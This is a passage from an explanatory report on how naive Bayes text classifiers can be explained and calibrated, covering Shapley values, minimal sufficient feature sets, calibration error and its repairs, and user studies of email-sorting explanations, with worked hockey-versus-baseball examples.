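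The two methods disagreed more on the voting records of members of the US House of Representatives. Možina and colleagues' charts of the six most informative votes matched fairly well for three votes and differed considerably for the other three. They attribute much of the difference to dependence between the votes. In ExplainD, too, naive Bayes and a support vector machine ranked the evidence for the same protein differently.

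Each of these charts can be an exact account of its own model, so two charts can differ without either being wrong. A tall bar is direct evidence about the model but only indirect evidence about hockey or proteins. If a hockey fan who posts often signs every message "Marta", *marta* will have a large weight for Hockey and strongly affect many decisions, though the name has nothing to do with the sport. Conversely, a model that allowed for the overlap between *stanley* and *cup* might give *cup* no weight, though the word would still be six times as common in hockey messages as in baseball messages.

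The amount of training data can also change how the words rank. Rennie and colleagues tracked the weights of 18 words that were good at separating newsgroups. The word with the smallest weight when the classifier had 10 to 100 training examples per category rose to eleventh place when it had 1,000. It rose because the classifier had better estimates, not because people had changed how they used the word.

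### Shapley values

Shapley values offer another way to divide a decision among words. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in the early 1950s as a fair division of a team's winnings among its players. In a text classifier the players are words and the winnings are the classifier's score. The method adds the words one at a time, records how much each changes the score, and averages the changes over every possible order:

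Shapley value of w = average over all orders of (score after adding w − score before adding w)

When words provide overlapping evidence, the credit each one gets depends on which is counted first. In the corrected calculation for *stanley* and *cup*, the two words together multiply the odds by 8. If *stanley* is counted first, it gets 2.08 and *cup* gets nothing. If *cup* is counted first, it gets 1.79 and *stanley* gets the remaining 0.29. Averaging the two orders gives *stanley* 1.18 and *cup* 0.90, so the two bars now split the credit for the same evidence.

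Naive Bayes ignores the overlap, so each word adds the same amount in every order and the averaging has no effect. Shapley values therefore cannot expose double counting in a naive Bayes classifier. They differ from weights of evidence only in their starting point. The usual method gives a word that has not yet joined its average contribution in a reference collection, such as the training messages, instead of zero. Lemaire and colleagues derived the result for naive Bayes:

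Shapley value of w = contribution of w in this message − average contribution of w

Suppose 10% of the reference proteins have the term *inner membrane*. The term's average contribution is then 0.1 × 5.44 + 0.9 × (−1.77), or −1.05. A protein with the term gets a Shapley value of 5.44 + 1.05 = 6.49, and a protein without it gets −1.77 + 1.05 = −0.72. If 90% of the reference proteins had the term, these values would be 0.72 and −6.49, even though the classifier's weights would be the same. The tall bars in a Shapley chart therefore mark evidence that is both strong and unusual in the reference collection.

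This can even reverse a bar's direction. For a model that adds up weighted inputs, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives an input's Shapley value as its weight times the difference between the input and its average. In the multinomial model, the input is a word count. The 100 training messages contain *game* 408 times, an average of 4.08 per message, while "stanley cup game" contains it once. Its Shapley value is therefore 0.22 × (1 − 4.08), or −0.69. The chart would show *game* as evidence against Hockey, although deleting the word would lower the odds for Hockey from 90:1 to 72:1. The bar is accurate, but few readers would guess that it compares this message with a much longer average message.

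Absent words also get bars. The training messages contain *pitch* 11 times, or 0.11 times per message, so its absence contributes −2.71 × (0 − 0.11), or +0.30, towards Hockey. Every other absent word that favours one of the folders would also get a small bar.

Lemaire and Clérot (2026), in *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values*, prove that in a two-category classifier the two measures differ by a fixed shift for each variable. A user who compares the same word in two messages will therefore see the same difference on either chart. But the shift varies from word to word, so the order of words within one message may differ between the charts.

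For problems with more than two categories, Lemaire and colleagues had proposed comparing each category with all the others and adding up the absolute values. Lemaire and Clérot warn that this sum loses the direction of a word's effect, so they keep a separate value for each category. The sum would show that *stanley* affected the sorting, but not which folder the word made more likely.

A designer must make two more choices before a Shapley value has a definite meaning. One is which score to divide among the words. Lemaire and colleagues divide the log-odds, but many tools divide the probability, and then a word's contribution depends on the order in which words are added, even for naive Bayes. In the hockey message, *stanley* raises the posterior by 32 percentage points, from 60% to 92%, if it is added first, and by 7 points if it is added last.

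The other choice is how to average over words not yet added. The interventional method draws them without regard to the words already added, while the observational method draws them from messages that contain those words. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* notes that only the interventional method guarantees that a feature the model never uses gets a value of zero. If a classifier used *stanley* and ignored *cup*, the observational method could still give *cup* a bar, because messages that contain *cup* are more likely to contain *stanley*.

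Lemaire and colleagues write their definition in the observational form but then average each variable by its overall frequency, which is the interventional method. The two methods differ for naive Bayes. Words that are independent within each folder are still correlated across the whole mailbox if both are more common in the same folder, as *stanley* and *cup* are in Hockey.

### Sets of words that guarantee a decision

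Shapley values give every word a share of the score. A minimal sufficient set is instead a group of features whose values guarantee the classifier's decision, whatever values the other features take. Removing any feature from the set breaks the guarantee. Researchers also call such a set an abductive explanation or a PI-explanation.

*Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) presents a fast algorithm for computing these sets. For each feature, the algorithm calculates how far the score would fall if the feature took its least favourable value. It then holds features at their actual values, starting with the one with the largest possible fall, until changing the others can no longer bring the score to zero.

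This calculation for the hockey example assumes that the only words are *stanley*, *cup*, *game* and *pitch*, that each can appear at most once, and that a tie goes to Baseball. Losing *stanley* would lower the score by 2.08, losing *cup* by 1.79 and losing *game* by 0.22. Adding *pitch* would lower it by 2.71. These drops total 6.80. The message's score is 4.50, so the words in a sufficient set must account for more than 2.30 of that total.

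The absence of *pitch* protects 2.71, which is enough on its own, so the smallest explanation of why "stanley cup game" went to Hockey is that it does not contain *pitch*. Without that word, even the prior is enough. *Stanley* and *cup* together protect 3.87 and form a second minimal set. *Stanley* and *game* protect exactly 2.30, which leaves a tie, so they are not a sufficient explanation. *Game* has a positive weight of evidence but belongs to neither minimal set.

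The sets also show how to change the decision. A change has to break both guarantees, so it must both add *pitch* and remove either *stanley* or *cup*.

Marques-Silva and colleagues use a classifier that predicts whether a radio listener is young or older from the stations the listener likes. For a listener who likes stations 1 and 3 and dislikes stations 2 and 4, it predicts *young* at about 13 to 1. Liking station 1 and disliking station 2 are together just enough to guarantee this prediction, because even the least favourable answers about the other stations would leave the odds at about 1.05 to 1. Disliking station 4 is evidence for *young*, with a weight of 1.16, but it belongs to no minimal set of answers that guarantees the prediction.

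Speed had been an obstacle to this approach. An earlier method could convert only 9 of 37 classifiers into logical diagrams within two hours and 32 gigabytes of memory. The new algorithm found a single minimal set in well under a millisecond.

Marques-Silva and colleagues also counted the minimal sets that explain each of 94,174 decisions, stopping at a million sets per decision. Some decisions had one set and others had at least a million, with an average of about 29,200. If a program displays only one of these sets, the choice is arbitrary, and the user may mistake that set for the only reason.

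*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a review in which either "tastes" and "good" or "tastes" and "refreshing" are sufficient for the prediction. Many explanation programs look for only one such set of words. Even a program that looks for several may miss the second pair if it does not allow sets to share a word.

The guarantee is also unrealistic, because it covers every combination of words, including messages nobody would write. A real vocabulary contains hundreds of words that favour Baseball, so a minimal set that guarantees Hockey for a three-word message would probably have to list many absent words. The method suits a ten-word classifier such as EluciDebug's much better.

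### Whether Shapley values overrate irrelevant features

In this literature, a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set and irrelevant otherwise. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) describes classifiers in which an irrelevant feature has a non-zero Shapley value, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one, or a relevant feature has a value of zero. In the worst case, a relevant feature has a value of zero while an irrelevant one has a non-zero value.

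*Explainability is Not a Game* illustrates that case with a classifier that predicts how many extracurricular activities a college student will take up. It predicts 1 for every honours student and 0, 4 or 7 for other students, depending on their household and field of study. For an honours student in the sciences from an urban household, honours status alone guarantees the prediction of 1. Yet its Shapley value is 0, while the field of study gets −0.5 and the household 0.08.

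The zero arises because increases and decreases in the average prediction cancel exactly over all the orders in which the features can be learned. The average over all combinations of features is 1.42, and learning first that the student is in the honours programme lowers it to 1. But if the field of study is already known, the average is 0.5, and the same information raises it to 1.

One objection is that the example treats categories as quantities. Its Shapley values explain why the predicted number is 1 rather than the average of 1.42, whereas the minimal set explains why the prediction is 1 rather than anything else. If the score is instead 1 when the classifier predicts one activity and 0 otherwise, honours status gets a Shapley value of 0.5 and the other two features get zero, as the critics would want.

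That change does not settle the matter. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones even when every input and output is true or false. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) acknowledges that the earlier examples treated categories as numbers and might have been rare, and extends the argument to models with numerical outputs. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers the objection that other definitions of Shapley values exist by saying that the critics used the well-established one.

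Another response is that the two methods have different aims. *The Struggles of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020), which predates the dispute, argues that even a trivial model can have more than one correct explanation. Shapley values divide a total fairly among all the features that contribute to it, while minimal sufficient sets identify features that are enough for one prediction. On this view, a non-zero value for an irrelevant feature is an error only if the reader takes it as a claim about sufficiency. That seems right, but labelling a bar chart "importance" encourages readers to take it that way.

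Naive Bayes avoids the worst case if the Shapley values divide the log-odds, the features record only whether each word is present, and the averaging is interventional. A word's presence then always pushes the score in the same direction, so its effects cannot cancel. A relevant word gets a value of zero only if the message being explained and every message in the reference collection contain it, or if none of them do.

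The milder faults remain. *Game* is irrelevant in the four-word example but gets a positive Shapley value unless every training message contains it. An irrelevant word can also outrank a relevant one. Suppose a classifier uses two words, with weights of 2 and 0.5, and a message needs words with a total weight of more than 1 to keep its folder. Only the word with the weight of 2 is relevant. If 90% of the reference messages contain that word and 10% contain the other, the relevant word has a Shapley value of 0.2 and the irrelevant word has 0.45.

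Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, propose keeping Shapley's averaging but changing the score. A set of features scores 1 if it guarantees the decision and 0 otherwise, so irrelevant features always get zero. For naive Bayes, this works like a weighted vote, where each feature's votes equal the fall it prevents. In the hockey example, a set needs more than 2.30 votes to guarantee the decision.

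| Feature of the message | Weight of evidence | Votes | In a minimal sufficient set? | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *stanley* present | 2.08 | 2.08 | yes | 0.17 |
| *cup* present | 1.79 | 1.79 | yes | 0.17 |
| *game* present | 0.22 | 0.22 | no | 0 |
| *pitch* absent | 0 | 2.71 | yes | 0.67 |

The corrected scores satisfy the critics' definition of relevance, but they assign most of the relevance to a word the message does not contain. A user who wants to know which words in the message pointed to hockey would learn more from the weights.

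It is less clear how often the choice of method matters in practice. Marques-Silva and colleagues tested naive Bayes classifiers for census records and for spam. They compared the five features that the program SHAP ranked highest with the five that appeared most often in minimal sufficient sets, and the two lists overlapped substantially in most cases.

Létoffé and colleagues found weaker agreement when they compared rankings and gave the top places more weight. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, agreement between SHAP and the corrected scores averaged between 0.31 and 0.53 on two datasets classified by logistic regression, which adds up weights as naive Bayes does. The two lists can therefore share many features but differ on which one has the tallest bar.

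Corrected scores may also be too hard to compute exactly for large models. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) accepts the criticism of the usual scores but points out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is computationally hard even for some very simple kinds of classifier. Any measure that always gives irrelevant features zero and relevant ones a nonzero score is at least as hard to compute, so Létoffé and colleagues estimate their scores by sampling.

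## How far the displayed confidence can be believed

A user will probably read the 98.9% beside "stanley cup game" as the chance that Hockey is the right folder. That reading is justified only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches the share of its predictions that are correct. Naive Bayes tends to be poorly calibrated because it treats related words as separate evidence.

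### Measuring calibration

A single prediction can't show whether a classifier is calibrated, since the message either belongs in the folder or doesn't. Testing calibration requires many messages whose correct folders are known, preferably none of them from the training set. The usual method is to group the messages into bins by confidence, then compare each bin's average confidence with its share of correct predictions. A reliability diagram plots the share of correct predictions against average confidence. Points for a well-calibrated classifier lie near the diagonal, and those for an overconfident one lie below it.

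Suppose the owner of the hockey and baseball folders checks 200 new messages. With two folders, the predicted folder always has a probability of at least 50%, so only the upper bins contain any messages.

| Confidence | Messages | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 10 | 55% | 50% | 5 |
| 60–70% | 10 | 65% | 60% | 5 |
| 70–80% | 10 | 75% | 70% | 5 |
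| 80–90% | 20 | 85% | 75% | 10 |
| 90–100% | 150 | 99% | 86% | 13 |

The expected calibration error reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap weighted by the number of messages in each bin:

ECE = Σ (messages in bin / all messages) × |share correct − average confidence|

The calibration error here is (10×5 + 10×5 + 10×5 + 20×10 + 150×13) / 200 = 11.5 points, or 0.115. For comparison, *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) reports errors of about 0.035 to 0.065 for several current text classifiers, some of them after recalibration.

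Opposite errors within a bin can cancel out in the score, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out. If a bin holds 50 messages at 92% confidence, all correct, and 50 at 98%, of which 45 are correct, its average confidence and its accuracy are both 95%, so it shows no gap. The score also depends on the number of bins and tends to overstate the true error, according to *V-ECE* (2026). A low score doesn't make a classifier useful, either. If 60% of new messages are about hockey, a program that files everything in Hockey with 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

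### The right folder with the wrong percentage

To choose correctly between two folders, a classifier only needs a probability on the right side of 50%. *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss* (Domingos and Pazzani, 1997) gives the example of a case whose true probability is 0.51 but for which naive Bayes calculates 0.99, which is badly wrong but still leads to the best available decision.

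They also work through a case with two equally likely categories and three pieces of evidence, A, B and C, where B is an exact copy of A. The correct calculation ignores B, while naive Bayes in effect counts A twice. Let p be the probability of the first category given A alone, and q its probability given C alone. The correct rule chooses the first category when

q > 1 − p

and naive Bayes chooses it when

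q > (1 − p)² / [p² + (1 − p)²]

Let p be the probability of the class given A alone, and q the probability given C alone. Over all possible values of p and q, naive Bayes and the correct rule make different decisions in two narrow regions that cover about a tenth of the total area. Counting the copy of A as separate evidence changes the decision only when C points the other way and is stronger than one copy of A but weaker than two. The probability naive Bayes reports is wrong far more often. If p is 0.9 and C is uninformative, the correct probability is 90%, but naive Bayes gives 98.8%.

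Naive Bayes can be accurate and overconfident at the same time. On 28 datasets, including medical and voting records, Domingos and Pazzani found that it averaged 79.1% accuracy, compared with 77.2% for a leading decision-tree program. The amount of dependence between attributes explained only about 4% of the variation in the difference in accuracy between the two methods. Seeing the classifier usually pick the right folder therefore gives a user little reason to trust its percentages.

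### Longer messages and higher confidence

If the sender pastes "stanley cup game" twice, the message contains no new information about its subject. The multinomial model nevertheless multiplies in every word again:

1.5 × (8 × 6 × 1.25)² = 5,400

The odds rise from 90:1 to 5,400:1, which raises the displayed confidence from 98.9% to 99.98%. The logarithmic correction for repeated words that Rennie and colleagues proposed would reduce the new odds to about 987:1, but the displayed confidence would still be 99.9%.

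Ordinary long messages have the same effect without any pasting. Suppose the folders are the same size and the words in a message favour Hockey by an average weight of 0.1. A 20-word message then has a total weight of 2 and a posterior of 88% for Hockey, while a 100-word message has a total of 10 and a posterior of 99.995%. Every ten additional words divide the odds for Baseball by about 2.7. This growth would be correct if the words were independent evidence, but much of a long message repeats information about the subject already given in its first few lines.

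Bennett (2000), in *Assessing the Calibration of Naive Bayes' Posterior Estimates*, reports that the posterior approaches zero or one exponentially as a document gets longer. Bennett argues that this is too fast, essentially because of the independence assumption. A confidence display for long emails would therefore show nearly 100% most of the time, whether the folder was obvious or doubtful.

### Measurements of the error

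The best-known measurements of overconfidence in naive Bayes use tables of records, not text. In *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning*, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) compared ten learning methods on eight two-category problems, including medical data and letter recognition. Naive Bayes pushed its probabilities towards 0 and 1, while logistic regression, which fits its weights together, was well calibrated without correction.

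Zadrozny and Elkan (2001), in *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers*, measured how much money bad probabilities can cost. A charity wanted to know which past donors to ask again, when only about 5% would give. The best policy was to write to anyone whose expected gift was more than the 68 cents each request cost. Using the probabilities from naive Bayes, the charity would have made $9,531 on the 96,367 people in the test set, less than the $10,560 it would have made by writing to everyone. Recalibrating the same classifier raised this to $14,642.

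They also measured the squared difference between each probability and the outcome. The original naive Bayes probabilities had a larger error (0.101) than giving everyone the same average probability (0.096). The same was true on a second dataset, where the errors were 0.134 and 0.112. Yet naive Bayes ranked likely donors well, so its scores contained useful information even though the percentages were inaccurate.

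More recent measurements suggest that poor estimates for rare values add to the problem. *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Naive Bayes* (2026) tested naive Bayes with Laplace smoothing on three datasets, again not text. On one with 118 features, the calibration error was 0.119. Better smoothing alone did not change this, but combining it with weights based on how much each feature reveals about the category cut the error by 41%. On the other two datasets, better smoothing alone cut the error by 32% and 37%, and with the weights added, the error fell by 67% and 70%.

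In *Improving Multi-Class Calibration through Normalization-Aware Isotonic Techniques*, Arad and Rosset (2025) tested naive Bayes and other models on Reuters news stories, newsgroup posts and Yelp reviews. Recalibration improved simple models such as naive Bayes more than advanced ones such as BERT, an older language model. This suggests that the simple models were less well calibrated to begin with, though the advanced ones were not always well calibrated either. On posts from 20 newsgroups, one version of BERT was right 75% of the time and had a calibration error of 12 percentage points.

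A text classifier that adds up word weights need not be overconfident. *FakeSpotter* (2026) describes a misinformation detector that uses logistic regression and shows users its results in risk bands. In its reliability diagrams, predicted probabilities match observed frequencies reasonably well across most of the range.

### Repairs and their effect on the bars

A designer can correct the percentages without retraining the classifier, by using messages with known folders to learn how its scores relate to the outcomes. Sigmoid scaling, also called Platt scaling, does this with two numbers. Applied to the log-odds, it gives

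new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

where a and b are the values that best match the outcomes. If a is 1/2 and b is zero, the log-odds for "stanley cup game" fall from 4.50 to 2.25, and the confidence falls from 98.9% to 90.5%. The designer can halve every bar to match, giving 1.04 for *stanley*, 0.90 for *cup*, 0.11 for *game* and 0.20 for the prior. The bars keep their order and still add up to the result. If b is not zero, it can have its own bar or join the prior's, but it can also change a close decision.

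With more than two folders, a related method called temperature scaling divides all the log scores by the same number. Dividing by 2, for example, halves the log-odds between any two folders.

Sigmoid scaling doesn't always suit naive Bayes. Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beta calibration*, found that the scores from naive Bayes can be so skewed that the method makes the probabilities worse. Their alternative treats the two ends of the scale separately. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (2026), which applies it to naive Bayes, gives the formula

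new log-odds = a log p + b log(1 − p) + c

where p is the original probability. When b equals −a, this is the same as sigmoid scaling of the log-odds, so the designer can rescale the bars. For other values the formula bends the scale, and no single multiplier will make the bars add up to the new percentage. The same problem arises if a designer applies a sigmoid to the probability instead of the log-odds. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, notes that classifiers which already produce probabilities need the conversion to log-odds first.

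Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It puts the messages in order of score and averages the outcomes of neighbours that are out of order. Suppose five messages have hockey scores of 60%, 80%, 90%, 97% and 99%, and the second, fourth and fifth are about hockey. Writing 1 for hockey and 0 for anything else, the outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The second and third are out of order, so the method gives both a probability of 50%. The five probabilities then form a staircase of 0%, 50%, 50%, 100% and 100%. In practice, it takes far more than five messages to make the steps believable.

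Binning also discards differences between scores. Zadrozny and Elkan sorted their training examples by score, divided them into ten groups of equal size, and replaced each score with the share of positive examples in its group. This produced the extra $5,111 for the charity, but the program could give only ten different probabilities and could no longer rank examples within a group.

If the displayed percentage rises in steps as the score increases, a word may not change it. For example, if scores of 91.8% and 98.9% fall on the same step, the display might show 85% for both "stanley cup game" and "cup game", although *stanley* has a bar of 2.08. A word with a tiny bar could move the percentage by ten points if the score is near the edge of a step.

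The nomogram avoids this conflict because, unlike a display with only bars and a percentage, it has a separate scale for converting the total into a probability. A designer could redraw that scale after any of these repairs and leave the word rulers unchanged. The words would still add up to the total, and the user would read the corrected percentage from the scale.

Keeping the bars additive can make the percentage less accurate. On newsgroup posts, Arad and Rosset reduced the calibration error of one version of BERT from 12.0 points to 6.2 with temperature scaling and to 2.0 with their own form of isotonic regression. For another language model, the error fell from 12.8 points to 4.7 and 1.9, respectively. The difference between the methods may be larger or smaller for naive Bayes.

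The more flexible recalibration methods also need more data. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that isotonic regression suited naive Bayes better than sigmoid scaling with plenty of examples. With fewer than about 200 to 1,000 examples for recalibration, sigmoid scaling did better for every method they tested. A user with 100 filed messages would have to use sigmoid scaling, and would need to hold some messages back from training or file more.

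None of these repairs removes the effect of length, because each uses only the final score. After halving, the doubled hockey message still has a confidence of 98.7%, compared with 90.5% for the original. Bennett tried a formula that slows the growth of the estimates. A length-dependent correction could help, but it would give *stanley* a shorter bar in a long message than in a short one.

### Uncertainty about a word's weight

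A confidence of 98.9% describes one message, given the word probabilities in the model. It doesn't show how accurately the classifier has estimated those probabilities. The confidence intervals on a nomogram do, and Možina and colleagues calculate them from the number of training examples behind each mark. The variance of a value's weight is

1 / [Nₐ × P(c|a) × P(not c|a)] − 1 / [N × P(c) × P(not c)]

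where Nₐ is the number of examples with value a and N is the number of all examples. The 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this variance on either side of the weight.

In the Titanic data, the weight for being female is 1.74, with an interval of about 1.56 to 1.93. The weight for being a child is 0.83, with an interval of about 0.47 to 1.20. The second interval is about twice as wide because there were only 109 children aboard, compared with 470 women and girls.

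Applied to the smoothed word counts, the same formula gives a rough idea of the uncertainty in the hockey example. The last row is for an invented word that occurs once in the hockey messages and never in the baseball messages.

| Word | Smoothed counts, hockey and baseball | Weight | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| game | 250 and 160 | 0.22 | 0.03 to 0.42 |
| cup | 30 and 4 | 1.79 | 0.75 to 2.83 |
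| stanley | 20 and 2 | 2.08 | 0.63 to 3.53 |
| zamboni | 2 and 1 | 0.47 | −1.93 to 2.87 |

The bar for *zamboni* is twice as tall as the bar for *game*, but the word occurred only once, which is too little to show which folder it favours. If it had occurred twice, its weight would be 0.88 and its interval would still include zero, running from about −1.4 to 3.1. The formula is unreliable for such small counts, and two occurrences in the same message hardly count as two separate observations.

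Možina and colleagues also put an interval on the final probability, which runs from 0.87 to 0.92 for a woman travelling first class. For "stanley cup game", adding up the variances, including the prior's, gives a range of about 93% to 99.8% around the displayed 98.9%.

These intervals account for limited data but not for errors caused by the independence assumption. For an adult man in the Titanic's crew, naive Bayes gives a 14% chance of survival, with an interval of about 12% to 17%. That is well below the crew's actual survival rate of 24%. Data on more people would narrow the interval without moving it towards the right answer. A user may take a narrow interval as a sign that the percentage is accurate, even though naive Bayes is still double-counting overlapping evidence.

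### What a user can infer from "99%"

When an uncorrected naive Bayes display shows 99% for one of two folders, the classifier's score for that folder was about 99 times its score for the other. If messages are of similar length, the user can reasonably expect those shown at 99% to be in the right folder more often than those shown at 70%.

A reader can take a displayed confidence of 99% to mean one mistake in a hundred only if a record shows that earlier predictions with similar confidence were right about that often. In the invented mailbox of 200 messages, those in the highest confidence bin had an average confidence of 99%, but the classifier put 14% of them in the wrong folder. The mailbox's owner should expect about one mistake in seven at that confidence level, as long as new mail resembles the messages that were checked.

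Even a corrected figure of 86% would be an average over different kinds of mail. The classifier might file nearly every message from the hockey league correctly and make most of its mistakes on messages from the colleague named Stanley. A message from Stanley could then have much more than a 14% chance of being misfiled.

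## What people said and did while reading the displays

A group of researchers centred on Oregon State University gave students explanations of text classifiers and recorded what the students said and did, to find out which wrong conclusions people draw from a chart or a percentage. Calculation shows only which wrong conclusions these displays allow.

Most of these studies used the think-aloud method, in which participants say what they are thinking as they work. Researchers then sort the remarks into categories and count them. The method can reveal misreadings that researchers did not think to ask about, but it is a poor guide to how common they are. The think-aloud studies here had 9 to 22 participants, and the counts depend on how much people talk and how the researchers define the categories. The counts also leave out errors that participants do not voice, since a person who confidently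 mistakes the tallest bar for the deciding word has no reason to mention it.

### Keywords, rules and similar messages on paper

The earliest of these studies, *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning* (Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues, 2007), had 13 participants, all students with no background in computer science. It used 122 emails that an employee of the energy company Enron had filed in four folders: Personal, Resume, Bankrupt and Enron News. Participants looked through 40 filed messages to learn the folders. They then spent 15 minutes with each of three kinds of explanation, checking the program's folder choices on printouts and marking corrections in pen.

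The keyword explanation used a naive Bayes classifier and listed up to five words in the message that most favoured the chosen folder, then up to five that counted most against it. The similarity explanation used the same classifier. It showed the training message whose removal would have lowered the folder's score the most, and outlined up to five words that the two messages shared. The rule explanation came from another program, Ripper, which learns rules such as "put the email in Resume if it comes from this sender".

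After each block, participants predicted where the program would file a new message and explained why it had filed another message where it did. At the end, they ranked the three kinds of explanation.

| Explanation | Ranked easiest to understand | Ranked favourite | Predicted the folder | Explained a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 9 of 13 | 7 of 13 | nearly all | most gave a rule |
| Keywords | 3 of 13 | 3 of 13 | nearly all | nearly all gave keywords, some of them correct |
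| Similar message | 1 of 13 | 3 of 13 | 4 of 13 | 3 came close |

The keyword and similarity explanations described the same classifier, so the gap between them suggests that the form of an explanation matters a good deal. The comparison with rules is harder to interpret, because Ripper filed 75% of the messages correctly and naive Bayes only 60%. Stumpf and colleagues found that accuracy did not predict participants' ratings, but 13 people are too few to rule out an effect. Several participants enjoyed the similarity explanation because it opened with "Wow!", so liking an explanation was not the same as understanding it.

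The tests show that people had learned that the classifier works from words, but not that anyone knew how it combines them or whether removing a particular word would have changed the decision.

In the keyword explanation, the list of words that counted against the chosen folder caused the most trouble. According to its heading, the program would be more sure of the folder if those words were not in the message. Nobody said anything good about this list, and one participant said, "I guess I really don't understand what it's doing here." The words on the list were all present in the message, although the group's later papers cite this study as evidence that people struggle with absent words. People were confused by evidence against the chosen folder, which was described by asking them to imagine the words gone.

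The rules, which participants understood best, did use the absence of words. One rule put a message in Personal if it did not contain *Enron*, *process*, *term* or *link*. The researchers did not separately test how well people understood that rule, but a direct statement about a missing word may be easier to follow than a list of negative keywords.

Stumpf and colleagues suggested listing absent words that support the folder, or dropping the negative list. Dropping it would make the explanation simpler but one-sided.

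One participant objected that a similarity explanation had *points* as its only keyword, mistaking a limit of the display for a fault in the classifier. The classifier had used all the words in the message, but the explanation outlined only the strongest words that the two messages shared.

Participants also judged the words by their meaning. One called *day*, *soon* and *listed* "incredibly arbitrary keywords". Of the 331 criticisms and suggestions analysed, 53% were about adding or removing words, and so about which words should count. A word can seem arbitrary and still have a large weight, so a reader who relies on meaning may dismiss a word that strongly influenced how the message was classified.

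*Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems* (Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues, 2009) also reports this experiment, with the same 13 people, as the first of three. The two papers therefore count as one study of how people read explanations.

### Absent words and probabilities

*Explanatory Debugging* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2010), a study of nine psychology and human-computer interaction students, showed more clearly whether people expect a classifier to use absent words. The researchers gave the students transcripts of people looking for errors in spreadsheets, with each segment labelled Seeking Information, Information Gained, Information Lost or None. They told the students that a computer had chosen the labels, but a researcher had chosen them and the team had then changed 30% at random.

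Participants corrected labels for 30 minutes without explanations and then described how they thought the computer worked. For another 20 minutes they used transcripts with explanations. Each explanation gave two reasons for the chosen label and two against each of the other labels. Then they described the computer's method again.

Before the explanations, almost everyone thought the computer looked for single keywords. Two people mentioned combinations of words, and nearly half mentioned punctuation. Nobody thought it used the absence of a word or punctuation mark.

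The participants did not expect a computer to reason from absence, yet they did so themselves. When they explained how the computer *should* choose a label, they cited the absence of words and punctuation about a third as often as their presence. They also chose labels by elimination 34 times.

People with that expectation will assume that a Bernoulli classifier's chart of the words in a message is complete. Telling people about absent words may not be enough. In a later experiment with 74 people, many rated such explanations as unhelpful.

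The explanations changed people's mental models. Afterwards, seven of the nine participants thought the computer used relationships between parts of the transcript, and five described its reasoning as probabilistic. But Kulesza and colleagues report that participants treated these probabilities as consistent rules. They connect this with the "outcome approach", which Konold identified in *Informal conceptions of probability* (1989) from interviews with 16 undergraduates. Some of the students took a question about chance as a request to predict whether something would happen next, and afterwards judged the prediction simply right or wrong.

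A puzzle about a die with five black sides and one white side illustrates the pattern. In six rolls, five blacks and one white are more likely than six blacks, by 40% to 33%. Konold, Pollatsek and colleagues (1993), in *Inconsistencies in Students' Reasoning about Probability*, recall that 7 of 12 undergraduates chose six blacks as more likely. One reasoned that black was the most likely result of each roll, so every roll would come up black.

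A confidence display can lead people to make the same mistake. Suppose a well-calibrated classifier assigns six unrelated messages to Hockey, each with 83% confidence. Exactly one error is more likely than none, for the same reason as with the die. A person using the outcome approach would expect all six to be right and would take a single error as proof that the display was wrong.

The evidence that the nine students thought this way is weak. One of them said that the computer "goes with the code with the strongest keyword or situation". This is partly correct, because a naive Bayes classifier always picks the category with the highest posterior and gives the same message the same label until the training data change. The uncertainty is about whether that label is right. The student was more clearly wrong that the strongest keyword decides the label, since the classifier adds up all the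 evidence. No classifier had produced these labels, so the explanations could not describe a real calculation.

People also switch between ways of thinking about chance. Konold and colleagues asked students which of four sequences of five coin flips was most likely, and 72% correctly said all four were equally likely. When the next question asked which was *least* likely, only 38% gave that answer. Someone can therefore answer one question correctly despite faulty reasoning, or make an odd remark that doesn't reflect a settled belief. The same caution applies to the 2007 comprehension tests, which used one message for each task.

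### Correcting an email sorter with sliding bars

The largest think-aloud study used the email prototype with bars that slide between Required and Forbidden. *Fixing the Program My Computer Learned* (Kulesza, Wong and colleagues, 2009) gave an early account of the study, and the 2011 article gave a fuller one. Both papers report on the same sessions, with the same 11 pairs of students, mailbox and average number of difficulties, and they quote the same remarks from participants with the same identification numbers.

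The 22 participants, six pairs of women and five of men, had used email but had not studied computer science. The partners in each pair already knew each other, and working together gave them a reason to talk. After a 20-minute tutorial and five minutes looking at the folders, they had 40 minutes to file messages from an inbox of 50 and improve the program's future predictions. The mail came from three Enron employees. Each of five folders (Bankruptcy, Enron News, Personal, Resumes and Systems) began with 20 training messages. The classifier did not learn from messages that participants dragged into folders, which encouraged them to use the bars.

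Two researchers coded the conversations using categories adapted from *Six Learning Barriers in End-User Programming Systems* (Ko, Myers and Aung, 2004), a study of beginners learning to program. They found a mean of 29 difficulties per session, ranging from 7 to 66. The percentages in the 2009 paper imply a total of 322 difficulties.

| Difficulty | What a participant said | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
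| Choosing which word or message to change (selection) | "What kind of words should tell the computer to [file this] to Systems?" | 132 | 41.0% |
| Working out how changes affect predictions (coordination) | "Why didn't it change it?" | 92 | 28.6% |
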